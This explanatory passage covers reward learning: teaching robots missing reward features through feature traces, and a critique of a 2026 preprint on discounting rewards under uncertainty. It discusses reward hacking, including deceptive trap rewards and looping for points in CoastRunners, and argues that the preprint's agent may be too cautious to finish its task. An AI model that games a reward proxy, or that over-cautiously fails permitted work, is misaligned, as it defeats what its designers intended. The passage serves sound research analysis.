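A low β does not prove that a feature is missing, since a clumsy push also looks inefficient. A robot can also fail to detect a missing feature, because with enough features some combination will explain almost any single correction, and it may take many corrections to rule out every combination. The experiments covered only arm movements with a few features.

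### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot has detected that a feature is missing, a person can teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) introduced the feature trace, a movement along which the missing feature's value steadily decreases. To teach a robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels safe. They repeat this in a few directions and from different heights.

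The robot fits a small neural network that takes the positions of its joints and nearby objects and produces a number between 0 and 1. Each trace provides many training examples because every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace with 20 states gives 190 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 1,900. The network also trains on another 90 pairs so that all the traces have similar starting values and similar ending values. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0 and then uses the person's original correction to adjust that weight.

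Bobu and colleagues first tested this with an expert and a real seven-joint arm. They taught six features, including distance from the table, keeping a cup upright, and staying further from a person's front than from their side. The expert recorded 20 traces for each of the simpler features and 40 for the two harder ones. The learned rewards worked better in new situations than rewards learned from full demonstrations, and required much less human input.

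The researchers also ran a user study in which people new to the method taught features to a simulated robot arm. According to a longer version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), participants taught good features and found the process intuitive.

The designer's choices still affected the result. The network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers gave it only positions for some features and only orientations for others. Choosing between them requires knowing roughly what the missing feature is. Someone also has to notice the problem and correct the robot before any teaching starts, which is reasonable to expect when a robot holds a cup over a laptop, but not when the problem is a rare and irreversible accident.

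### Discounting rewards under uncertainty

The 2026 preprint *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* proposes a simpler form of caution. The agent keeps five separate estimates of the value of each action and receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. It scores an action by

score = average value / (1 + λ(ασ₁ + βσ₂))

where σ₁ is the spread of the five estimates and σ₂ is the spread of the ratings. (This β is only a weight, with no connection to the reliability of a designer.) In the experiments λ was 2 and the other two weights were 0.5, so the denominator was 1 + σ₁ + σ₂.

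This formula has a serious flaw when values are negative. If two actions both have an average value of −4, and their total spreads are 0 and 3, their scores are −4 and −1, so the agent prefers the uncertain action. The preprint proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values, but its own test environment subtracts 0.1 from the reward at each step, so negative values are likely. Subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average value would avoid this problem. The preprint rejects subtraction partly because the result can become negative, but that doesn't matter when an agent is only ranking actions.

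The main tests used grids with a goal worth 10 and trap cells that paid a deceptive reward of 4. The headline claim is a 93.6 percent reduction in trap visits on the largest grid, from about 4,290 with a standard algorithm to 274. There are several reasons to doubt it:

- Another table in the preprint gives 10 trap visits for the same method on the same size of grid, also over the last 100 episodes.
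- One of the simulated annotators was much noisier at traps than elsewhere, so the ratings in effect marked the cells to avoid. This doesn't explain everything, because visits on the smallest grid still fell from 16.2 to 4 when the agent used only its own estimates.
- On that grid, the agent's true return was −4.0. This is exactly what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps at a cost of 0.1 each and never reaching the goal.
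- The reported gap between proxy return and true return is 3.2, but the two returns are 9.1 and −4.0, a difference of 13.1. The reduction from the standard agent's gap of 77.6 is therefore 83 percent, not the reported 95.9 percent.
- The main comparison table includes only four of the nine competing algorithms.

The preprint attributes the method's low reward on the largest grid, an average of 1.23, to its success in avoiding traps. But an agent that avoided the traps and walked straight to the goal would earn about 8. The results are at least as consistent with an agent that has become too cautious to do its task as with one that has learned what the designer wanted. The proof of convergence doesn't show which explanation is right, because it covers a different rule, in which uncertainty reduces each reward rather than the estimated value of an action.

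The spread of value estimates also measures the wrong kind of uncertainty for most hand-written rewards. The CoastRunners targets gave the same points on every lap, so after enough laps, all five estimates would probably agree that circling earns a high score. They would be accurate about the score but would not show whether the designer cared about it. Disagreement among the annotators could show this, but the preprint did not test the method with real people, who might all overlook the same flaw.
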